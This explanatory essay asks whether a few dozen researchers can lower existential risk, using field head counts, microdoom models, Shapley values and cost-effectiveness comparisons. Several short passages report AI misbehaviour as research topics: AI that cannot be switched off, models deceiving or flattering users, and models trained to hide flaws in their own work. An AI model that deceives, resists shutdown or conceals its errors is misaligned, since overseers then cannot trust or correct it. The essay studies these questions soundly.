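# Can a few dozen researchers reduce existential risk?

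## What does the question mean, and how many people are involved?

An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a collapse that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. People could survive such a collapse, for instance under a dictatorship that no one can ever remove or AI systems that no one can switch off. Specialists most often discuss the dangers of advanced AI, engineered organisms and nuclear war. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are also existential risks, but the fossil record limits how often nature can plausibly wipe out a species like ours, and most specialists worry more about human-made risks.

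The study of existential risk is a young field. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) traces it from early papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom through a 2008 essay collection, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, to Toby Ord's book for general readers, *The Precipice* (2020). For much of that time, everyone who worked on these risks full time could have fit in one lecture room. Whether so few people can change the odds of an existential catastrophe depends partly on what "change" means, which takes a little arithmetic to work out.

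### Thirty people and a tenth of a percentage point

Suppose thirty people work on a danger that has a 10% chance of ending civilisation this century, and their work reduces that chance to 9.9%. These numbers are invented, but 10% is a reasonable starting point. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between a third and a half put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster from AI at 10% or higher. The median answer was at least 5%. Forecasters with strong track records have been more doubtful of the risk.

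The group lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9%, a reduction of 0.1 percentage point, or one chance in a thousand. The same change is a 1% reduction in relative terms, which sounds larger. Imagine the century running a thousand times. In 900 runs there is no catastrophe, with or without the thirty researchers. In 99 the catastrophe happens despite their work, and in one they prevent it. People in the 901 runs without a catastrophe couldn't tell from survival alone whether the group had saved them. A group that prevented three catastrophes in a thousand runs but caused two others would also leave the risk at 9.9%, so the net figure could hide some damage.

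The usual way to value such a chance is by its expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If we count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving them all has an expected value of eight million lives, though the actual number saved will be either zero or eight billion. Qureshi, writing for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recommends using expected value as a guide, tempered by common sense and other rules of thumb.

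The group's average impact is 0.1 percentage point divided by thirty people, or about one chance in 30,000 each. Someone deciding whether to join needs to know the marginal impact instead, which is the change one more person makes given what the others are already doing. If the thirty have taken the most promising projects, a thirty-first might reduce the risk only from 9.9% to 9.899%, or by one chance in 100,000, which is less than a third of the average. The marginal impact can also be higher than the average. If thirty theorists have nobody able to explain their results to a government, adding one civil servant might help more than any of the theorists does.

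All of these sums hold only if the risk would have stayed at 10% without the thirty researchers. Other scientists might have found the same things a few years later and brought the risk down to 9.93% on their own. In that case the group's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is 0.03 percentage points, and the other 0.07 would have come anyway. The degree to which someone else would have done the same work, perhaps later, is called replaceability. It is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, since nobody can observe the world in which the group never formed.

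Arguments about small groups tend to confuse three questions. Did a group of thirty researchers have any effect? Would one more member add to it? Was the effect worth the salaries and the other work the thirty could have done? Answering yes to one leaves the others open. The group might solve the only problem that mattered and leave nothing for a newcomer to do. Or it might have achieved nothing so far because it lacks one skilled engineer, in which case adding that engineer would have a very large effect. And lowering one risk by a tenth of a percentage point is a poor result if the same people could have lowered another by half a point.

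### Where "a few dozen" comes from

The phrase fits the early history of two organisations fairly well. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford University in 2005 under Bostrom. Sandberg recalls that in its first years he was one of three salaried researchers besides the director, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Existential risk was only part of their work, because money was short and the institute took on projects that funders would pay for, many of them on the ethics of human enhancement. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. It peaked at about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic and closed in April 2024, after its faculty had frozen hiring and fundraising.

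The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, does mathematical research on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) includes two new full-time research fellows, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, among the year's notable developments. A third, Patrick LaVictoire, arrived in March 2015. In October 2016, MIRI was still only planning to grow its research team to between 13 and 17 people.

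Estimates for the whole world were not much larger. Around the time his book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Bostrom said in an interview on the Oxford Martin School's website that "probably about six people" were working on the control problem, which is how to keep a machine far more capable than its makers from acting against them. One participant recalls that at most 30 people were doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015. These figures are compatible because the control problem is only one part of that research. Later estimates were about 30 people for 2017 and about 50 full-time technical researchers for 2020.

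### From hundreds to thousands

Since then the AI safety community, meaning the people who work mainly on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, has grown beyond a few dozen researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed head count. McAleese had estimated about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 (two people working half time make one full-time equivalent), with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy and advocacy. For 2025 he estimated 1,100, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work.

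He listed organisations and estimated the relevant staff at each by looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published output, then making what he calls an intuitive guess. The technical list has 70 organisations, most of them tiny. The largest entries are the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40, the testing organisation METR with 31 and Google DeepMind with 30.

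*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023) also gives about 400 for 2022, but this is only partial confirmation because one of the three estimates it combines was adapted from McAleese's figures. The other two drew on a public database of AI safety staff and on a calculation that tried to include relevant academic work. The three averages for technical researchers differed widely, at 196, 267 and 580, and the final 90% interval ran from 200 to 1,000. The estimate of about 800 more people in supporting roles is close to a guess, since its interval ran from 2 to 2,357.

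The field probably did grow, but the rise from 400 to 1,100 is an unreliable measure of how much. McAleese included more organisations the second time, which pushes the later figure up. His estimates for earlier years are even less reliable, because his model uses each organisation's present staff count for every year since its founding. This gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010 and the whole field about 50 people in 2015. McAleese agreed that the 2015 figure was too high when the participant who remembered a lower number challenged it.

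People inside the listed organisations have said that some entries are too low and others too high. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is listed with 10 technical staff, but one of its researchers put the number at about 18. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge is listed with 25, but a member of staff there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work bore on the most advanced AI. The larger error is probably that the dataset leaves people out. A reader pointed out that each revision had raised the figures for past years by adding people who were already in the field then. If the pattern holds, the true number of technical researchers in 2025 was between 900 and 1,200, rather than the 600 listed.

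Qureshi makes a similar judgement. In a February 2026 article, she calls 1,100 a likely undercount because it covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, and suggests "a few thousand" people instead. No published tally supports her estimate, but it is consistent with the number of people being trained. AI safety research fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone, though not all of them will stay in the field. Even a few thousand people is a small field. The Nature Conservancy, one environmental charity among many, employs between 3,000 and 4,000 people, and the World Health Organization employs more than 8,000.

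### Counting papers instead of people

Lists of organisations miss university researchers who work on AI safety but call it something else. Searching published papers finds some of them. In 2026 a team used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019, and classified 2,328 as being about AI safety.

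| Conference year | Safety's share of all papers | Papers about AI safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The team then searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve had one, or about 16%. Nine papers are too few for the 2019 share to mean much, but the 2026 share is solid enough to show that most of the growth came from papers with no visible link to these groups, even though the number of linked papers grew thirtyfold.

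This complicates any claim about counterfactual impact. If about 800 safety papers a year now come from outside the dedicated community, outsiders might well have produced some of the community's 150 too. But the paper counts are also consistent with many outsiders having taken up the subject because a few dozen people had spent a decade making it respectable, in which case the early group deserves part of the credit for the outsiders' papers.

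The paper counts also miss a good deal of AI safety research, which appears as preprints, company reports and blog posts that never go to a conference. The search for links gave only a lower bound, missing perhaps a tenth of them. A more serious problem for this question is that nobody scored the papers for their relevance to existential risk. The largest category, with 657 papers, is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Another 298 concern robustness against inputs designed to fool a model, which matters for spam filters as well as for preventing catastrophe. Deciding which work is relevant is also a problem for the head counts. One critic of the 80,000 Hours estimate objected that counting only people who work "directly" on existential risk leaves out others whose research is technically indistinguishable from theirs.

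Neither kind of count shows who gets results. Price's law, a rule of thumb about scientific productivity, says that the square root of the number of people in a field produce half of its output. By that rule, about 20 of the 400 people in 2022 would have produced half the field's output, and about 33 of the 1,100 in 2025. No one has tested the rule on this field and it should be given little weight, but it is a reason to doubt that the field's influence has grown in proportion to its size.

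Several groups within the larger community still number only a few dozen people. Between 30 and 60 grantmakers worldwide allocate hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety. In McAleese's list, 11 people work at organisations that focus mainly on AI control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to), although larger laboratories also work on it. Outside AI, some dangers from engineered organisms have only dozens of specialists, such as the danger from mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses.

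## How much does one more researcher lower the risk?

Estimates of what one more person can do for AI safety usually start from the number of people already working on it. Three simple models from 2023 estimate the contribution of each researcher in a field of about 350 people. They measure it in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million absolute reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. The thirty imaginary researchers who cut a risk from 10% to 9.9% averted 1,000 microdooms, or about 33 each. The three models put one researcher's contribution at 10, 49 and 286 microdooms. None of them uses data on what safety researchers have achieved, so the estimates differ only because of the models' assumptions.

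### Three models and what goes into them

The figure of 49 comes from a model in which an ideal workforce of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and each doubling of the workforce up to that size helps equally. The initial risk must therefore be above 20%. A workforce of n people lowers the risk by A·ln(n)/ln(N), where A is 20 percentage points, N is 100,000 and ln is the natural logarithm. Growing from one person to 100,000 takes about 16.6 doublings, so each doubling lowers the risk by about 1.2 points.

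The value of one more person is the slope of that curve, A/(n·ln N). With A = 0.2 and ln N about 11.5, the next person to join a field of 350 averts 0.2/(350 × 11.5), or just under 50 microdooms. The next person averts 16 microdooms in a field of 1,100, which is McAleese's estimate of the field's size in 2025, and 580 in a field of 30.

The figure of 580 microdooms rests on a formula that assumes a few dozen people can do a great deal, so it can't be cited as evidence that they can. By that formula, thirty people lower the risk by 5.9 points and 350 people lower it by 10.2, so the first thirty achieve 58% of the reduction that all 350 do. This result comes from choosing a logarithm that starts at one person, not from observation. With that choice, going from one researcher to two lowers the risk as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000.

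The result depends much more on A, the amount by which an ideal workforce could lower the risk, than on N, the size of that workforce. Raising N from 100,000 to ten million only lowers the value of the 351st person from 50 microdooms to 35. Cutting A from 20 percentage points to 0.2, on the view that even an enormous workforce could do little, lowers that value from 50 microdooms to 0.5.

The model that gives 286 assumes that the 350 people are already lowering the risk by 10 percentage points. Because research output is very unequal, it also assumes a Pareto distribution in which a tenth of the people account for nine-tenths of the effect. The median researcher then averts 31 microdooms, and the researcher at the 90th percentile averts 269. The mean is even higher, at 286, because the top 35 people average about 2,570 each.

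But 286 is 10 percentage points divided by 350 people, so it would be the same if all 350 were equally good. It is also an average impact, not a marginal one. People who don't know how good they will be have a reason to use the mean instead of the median, since they might turn out to be among the few at the top. They would still need to know how much useful work is left to do, because marginal impact can be much lower than average impact. In the logarithmic model, the first 350 people avert an average of 291 microdooms each, while the 351st averts 50.

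The linear model has no diminishing returns. If growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, each of the 9,650 newcomers averts about 10 microdooms.

### Why a logarithm?

The best-known argument for logarithmic returns comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. He wanted a way to compare problems whose difficulty nobody knows. In his simplified picture, people solve a problem once their total effort reaches a hidden threshold. We can estimate that threshold fairly well for proofreading a long book, but we may not know it to within a factor of ten for building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. When we are that uncertain, we have little reason to think the threshold is more likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years than between 10,000 and 20,000,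 so each doubling of effort has about the same chance of solving the problem.

Suppose the threshold is between 100 and a million researcher-years. That range contains about 13 doublings, so each doubling has a 7.5% chance of producing the solution. In general, if the range runs from x to y, the chance of success after spending z is ln(z/x)/ln(y/x), and one more unit of effort adds 1/(z·ln(y/x)). Before any work is done, the researcher-year after the first 1,000 has a one in 9,200 chance of solving the problem. If the first 1,000 pass without success, that chance rises to one in 6,900, because the threshold must be above 1,000.

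The microdoom formula is the same expression with x set at one person, which amounts to assuming that a lone researcher might have been enough. If the work needs at least several teams and we set x at 100 people instead, the first thirty researchers achieve nothing, while the 351st averts 83 microdooms rather than 50.

A separate argument covers whole fields, which contain many problems of different sizes. Researchers tend to take the easiest and most valuable problems first, so Cotton-Barratt expects roughly logarithmic returns there too. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had accumulated at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. Drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern. Young fields may behave differently. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors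 grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. A field with a few dozen members is certainly new, so the square-root relationship may apply to it, though the number of top contributors is only a rough measure of progress.

The table shows how much the choice of curve matters. All four curves reach a reduction of 20 points at 100,000 people.

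| Assumed curve | First 30 people's share of what 350 achieve | Microdooms averted by the next person at 30 | At 350 | At 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm starting at 1 person | 58% | 580 | 50 | 16 |
| Logarithm starting at 100 people | 0% | 0 | 83 | 26 |
| Square root | 29% | 58 | 17 | 10 |
| Straight line | 9% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With 1,100 people, the highest estimate is 13 times the lowest. With 30 people, the estimates range from zero to 580. Models like these are therefore a very poor guide to what the early groups achieved, and a somewhat better guide for someone who might join now.

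All of this reasoning assumes ignorance about the problem, but people often know something about it. One reader of *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an article that relies on logarithmic returns, gave the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have produced a vaccine and distributed it to billions of people, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have. When a problem has a known minimum cost, early effort is worth less than logarithmic returns would imply, unless that effort attracts the later money.

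The article gives the opposite example of a heap of rubbish in a back garden, where each extra dollar removes about as much as the last. It also describes problems with no plan of attack, such as teleportation, where doubling the effort achieves almost nothing. Another reader had looked into adapting to extreme heat and found no organisations working on it, so a donor had nowhere to put the money.

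Returns also aren't logarithmic when the work has to be done in sequence. If a safety technique takes ten six-month experiments, and each depends on the result of the last, it will take five years whether the team has ten members or a hundred. AI safety includes several of these kinds of problem. We don't know how hard it is to find out why models deceive people, so it is reasonable to assume logarithmic returns for that problem. Testing each new model before its release is more like clearing the rubbish heap, but it has a deadline, and a team that finishes half the tests in time may achieve much less than half the benefit.

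### Risks near 50% are the easiest to move

These curves measure success in percentage points, as if a point were equally easy to remove at every level of risk. It may be more realistic to assume that a given piece of work changes the odds by the same ratio at every level. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% risk has odds of 1 and a 99% risk has odds of 99. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds.

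Work that lowers the log-odds by 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 0.905. This reduces a 50% risk to 47.5%, a fall of 2.5 percentage points. A 99% risk falls by only about 0.1 points, to 98.9%, and a 1% risk falls by about 0.09 points. For small changes in log-odds, the change in a probability p is approximately the change in log-odds multiplied by p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

A rule like this is plausible in practice because a 99% risk usually means that many things are going wrong at once, and fixing one of them doesn't stop the others from causing a catastrophe. When the risk is 1%, there is little left to prevent. The rule would fail if the whole 99% came from a single flaw that one engineer could repair.

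Experts' estimates have changed enough for this to matter. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, used to put the chance of human extinction from AI at 40–50%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 he lowered it to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A push of 0.1 would lower the risk by about 2.4 percentage points at his old estimate, but only by 0.5 to 0.7 at his new one. Another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

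Others have become more worried. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The magazine treats that timescale as an outlier even among people who fear AI. But disagreement about the risk affects how much people expect research to achieve. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and someone who puts it at 5% could agree that a new technique cuts the odds of disaster by the same proportion, and the first would still expect it to lower the risk by more than five times as many percentage points.

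### If someone else would have got there a year later

The calculations so far count a new researcher's work as if no one else would have done it, but scientists often reach the same result independently. If someone else would have found a result a year later, finding it sooner matters only if the danger arrives during that year.

Suppose Ana discovers a way to detect deception in AI models in 2030, and without her another team would have discovered it in 2031. If developers have the technique when the first truly dangerous system appears, the chance of catastrophe is 9% instead of 10%, a reduction of 10,000 microdooms. Ana's lead makes this difference only if the system appears during the year before the other team's discovery. If the system is equally likely to appear in any of the 20 years from 2030, the chance of that is 5%, so her counterfactual impact is 500 microdooms. With a five-year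 lead, it would be 2,500. It would also be 2,500 with a one-year lead if the system were sure to appear within four years, with each year equally likely. If the system could not appear before 2040, her one-year lead would not lower the risk by itself.

The work might still be worth something indirectly, because the other team could spend 2031 on the next problem. How long this advantage lasts depends on how fast the field grows. Cotton-Barratt suggests using logarithmic returns to estimate how much further ahead the field will be at each later date because of work done now. Adding one researcher-year to a total of 5,000 increases it by 0.02%. Once the total has doubled three times, to 40,000, the same researcher-year accounts for 0.0025%. If each doubling lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points, the value of that researcher-year falls from 3.5 microdooms to 0.4. The 2023 models leave out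 this decline because they count the people in the field at one moment, not the work done by the time the danger arrives.

Early members of a field may also bring in others, but it is easy to overestimate this effect. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI becomes dangerous soon, when the field has 1,000 members and today's recruit has brought in nobody else. In the other, it becomes dangerous much later, when the field has 100,000 members, ten of whom are there because of that recruit. The recruit has enlarged the field by 0.1% in the early case and 0.01% in the late one, an average of 0.055%. Multiplying the average number of people added by the average effect of each person gives 0.28%. This is five times too high because the recruit brings in others only in the future where the field is large and each person adds less to it.

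A researcher's impact also depends on who would otherwise have had the job. If an organisation would otherwise have hired someone 90% as good, the person it hires adds only a tenth of their work's value to that organisation. The total gain is larger if the runner-up fills a post that would have stayed empty, but most of it is lost if they leave the field. Where experienced supervisors are scarce, a new trainee may take up time that would have gone to a better one. Some research also increases the risk, so being hard to replace is not always a benefit.

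### Sharing the credit

People's counterfactual impacts don't always add up to their total impact. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives two examples. In the first, Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. The project would fail if either withdrew, so each has a counterfactual impact of 15, and their impacts add up to 30. In the second, Newton and Leibniz each invent calculus. The world would still have had calculus if either one had never lived, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, and their impacts add up to zero even though calculus was invented.

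The Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, divides credit among the members of a group so that their shares add up to exactly what the group achieved. Each member's share is the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the members could have joined. Alice adds nothing if she joins before Bob and 15 if she joins after him, so her Shapley value is 7.5, and so is his. Newton adds all of calculus if he comes first and nothing if he comes second, so he and Leibniz each get half the credit.

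The same method applies to hiring. Suppose an organisation creates a post worth 100 units and has three equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. Each applicant's counterfactual impact is zero, and the organisation's is 100. The Shapley values are 75 for the organisation and about 8.3 for each applicant. Most of the credit goes to whoever created the job, which is a reason to value founders and funders in a field with many qualified applicants.

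Sempere recommends using Shapley values to choose projects as well as to share credit. Alice and Bob could each have funded a separate project worth 10 units, for a total of 20, instead of the joint project worth 15. If they compare counterfactual impacts, each counts the full 15 for the joint project, so both choose it and the world gets 5 units less. Shapley values credit each of them with only 7.5 for the joint project, so both choose the separate ones. This works because both are still deciding. Once Bob has spent his money on the joint project, Alice's $1,000 produces 15 units there and only 10 elsewhere.

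Sharing credit can also lead people to make bad decisions. If a $5,000 programme will save three lives and another donor is 99.9% certain to fund it, an equal split credits a new donor with 1.5 lives, but the gift saves only 0.003 lives in expectation. The same money would do far more good by saving one person whom nobody else would help. Counterfactual impact is the right measure for someone deciding whether to join a field whose other members will carry on regardless. Shapley values are more useful to a group planning its work together.

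Shapley values are also very hard to calculate. An exact calculation for a group of thirty researchers needs an estimate of what each of about a billion possible subgroups would have achieved. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) discuss aid charities whose benefits come in jumps instead of rising smoothly with spending. They accept that Shapley values could handle such cases in principle, but argue that donors never have enough information to use them.

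### When AI systems do much of the research

By late 2026, the number of people in a field was no longer a good measure of the labour going into it. METR examined internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own AI systems. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

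At OpenAI, AI agents help much more with some research tasks than with others. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that they complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate is 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs trained models. When the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Because that answer concerns a large share of a team, it is weak evidence of the value of adding one more researcher.

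*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two ways human and AI work might combine. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a fixed amount of research, and it doesn't matter who does it. If humans contribute 1,000 researcher-years and AI systems contribute 99,000, another human year adds 0.001% to the total. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the research AI systems do, so output depends on human understanding multiplied by AI labour. A person who improves that understanding by 0.1% increases total output by 0.1%, or about 100 researcher-years in this example.

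*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents an economic model that allows for both possibilities. AI research consists of many tasks, some of which only humans can do, and plenty of work on one task can't fully make up for too little on another. As long as humans are the bottleneck, one more researcher adds ((1 − α)·R/L)^(1/σ) to research output. Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, R/L is output per human researcher, and σ, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61, measures how easily work on one task substitutes for work on another. The table applies the formula to a case in which AI supplies the labour of 99 researchers for every human researcher. The unit is the output of one researcher working without AI.

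| Share of tasks AI can do | Research output per human | Output added by one more human |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5 |
| 90% | 68 | 23 |
| 95% | 91 | 12 |
| 99% | 100 | 1 |

The value of another human rises as AI takes over most of the tasks, because each person can concentrate on the few that remain, and then falls back to where it started. It peaks when AI does roughly 85% of tasks. In this example, once AI does 99% of tasks, a human is one more unit of labour among a hundred, as in the additive model.

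The model describes AI research in general and leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so its exact figures shouldn't be applied to safety research. It also measures how much researchers produce but ignores how much time they have. Rodriguez points out that faster progress leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next. If AI makes safety researchers five times as productive but cuts the time left from ten years to two, they will get no more done than they would have without it.

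It is uncertain how long humans will remain the bottleneck. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say a shortage of human labour could slow AI progress, for instance if AI systems lack the taste to choose good research directions. They estimate that each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities has recently raised research productivity by about 9%, and they find that this figure has been rising. It would have to reach 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. In Tadepalli's simulations, a self-sustaining acceleration happens 49% of the time.

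AI systems may already be close to replacing human researchers in some safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of AI agents try to fix ten faults found in language models, such as deceiving or flattering users. The agents proposed training methods, tested them on small models and improved them over up to 48 hours. For seven of the faults, the researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training, while the people were paid $150 an hour.

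The comparison favoured the agents because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A follow-up had no human comparison but is in some ways more impressive. In about 60 hours, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to a score of 65% on a test of its behaviour. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

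All these tasks had a score that the agents could try to raise, but much of alignment research has no such score. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic is fairly hopeful about automating empirical work, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Conceptual work is harder to check, since often the only test is for people to think about it. The agents may not help much with the checking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* that training discourages models from pointing out flaws in their own work, because doing so would lower their score. The researchers interviewed for that article knew of no public test of whether a model is trustworthy enough to do safety research on its own.

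The value of one more researcher therefore depends increasingly on what that person can do. David Africa, writing about alignment research strategy, expects the returns to senior people with good judgement to rise sharply as the cost of running experiments falls, and wants funders to stop paying for more people to implement ideas. One reply to the additive and multiplicative models differs on how long judgement will stay scarce. It recommends working now on how to safely supervise AIs that do research, which would help with every other problem, and on policy and conceptual questions that AI will be slow to speed up.

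OpenAI has continued to put more people on safety while its agents improve. The time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because of new hires and partly because staff moved from other work.

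## Is a small reduction in risk worth its cost?

Averting one microdoom gives a one-in-a-million chance of saving all 8.2 billion people now alive, or about 8,200 lives in expectation. If a researcher averts one microdoom over a career that costs $10 million (say, $250,000 a year for 40 years, covering salary, support staff and computing), each expected life saved costs about $1,200. If the same career averts only a hundredth of a microdoom, the cost per life rises to about $122,000. Whether either is a good price depends on what else the money could buy.

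### The break-even for one career

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, the recommendations of an American charity evaluator, estimates that some global health charities save a life for between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (malaria nets). A career that costs $10 million has to avert between 0.22 and 0.35 microdooms to match that.

| Microdooms averted by a $10 million career | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
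|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82 | $122,000 |
| 0.1 | 820 | $12,200 |
| 0.22 | 1,800 | $5,500 |
| 0.35 | 2,900 | $3,500 |
| 1 | 8,200 | $1,220 |
| 16 | 131,000 | $76 |

The models of a researcher's contribution gave 10, 49 and 286 microdooms, all far above the break-even point, but more pessimistic assumptions lead to a different conclusion. If even an ideal workforce could lower the risk by only 0.2 percentage points instead of 20, the next researcher in a field of 1,100 would contribute 0.16 microdooms instead of 16 under the logarithmic model, at about $7,700 per expected life saved. For someone who is that pessimistic about the research and counts only people now alive, malaria nets are a better use of money.

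Several adjustments change the break-even, though none by a factor of ten. Malaria mostly kills children under five, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. If a child saved from malaria gains 60 years and the average person would lose 40 years to extinction, the figure Bostrom (2003) uses, the break-even rises to between 0.33 and 0.52 microdooms. It also rises if some existential catastrophes would leave people alive under a permanent dictatorship, because preventing those saves fewer lives. It would fall if the calculation included the smaller disasters that work on preventing extinction may also prevent.

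The charity figures are uncertain too. They are averages over grants from 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500 (GiveWell 2021, updated November 2025). Two grants for the same malaria medicine in March 2024 had estimated costs of $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. GiveWell expects the cost to rise as donors fully fund the best opportunities. Still, these estimates are supported by good trials, and no estimate in microdooms has comparable evidence. A career at the break-even point also has less than one chance in two million of preventing a catastrophe, and some people doubt that anyone should act on such low odds.

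### What a government should pay

Governments in rich countries spend much more than $5,500 to save a life. US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

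In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this standard to a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and put the chance of one at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. They project that the package would cost less than $400 billion and lower the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

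The world will have fewer than nine billion people during that decade, so if such a catastrophe happens, an American's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. They discount the benefit by 7% a year, the highest rate US regulators use, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, is by itself more than the cost.

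These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, the $11.8 million value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weak part of the argument is the size of the reduction. To defend a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, they ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is plausible if the ten-year risk is 1.85%, because the package would have to remove only about a twentieth of it. If the risk is a tenth as large, the package would have to remove more than half. With their cautious inputs, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points.

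We can also learn little from the result about AI safety research in particular. More than nine-tenths of the itemised cost is for defence against pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much of the reduction in risk would come from each part.

The package would look much worse to a charitable donor. A 0.1-point reduction saves at least five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is low by the standards of American road safety, but about 15 times the price of saving a life with malaria nets. A government that would never have spent the money on nets should buy the package, but a donor who is choosing between the two and counts only people now alive should want a project that lowers the risk much more cheaply.

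### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with a rough calculation. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year of GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. This is the value of removing the whole risk, so it is an upper limit on what to spend and doesn't yet account for how well the spending works.

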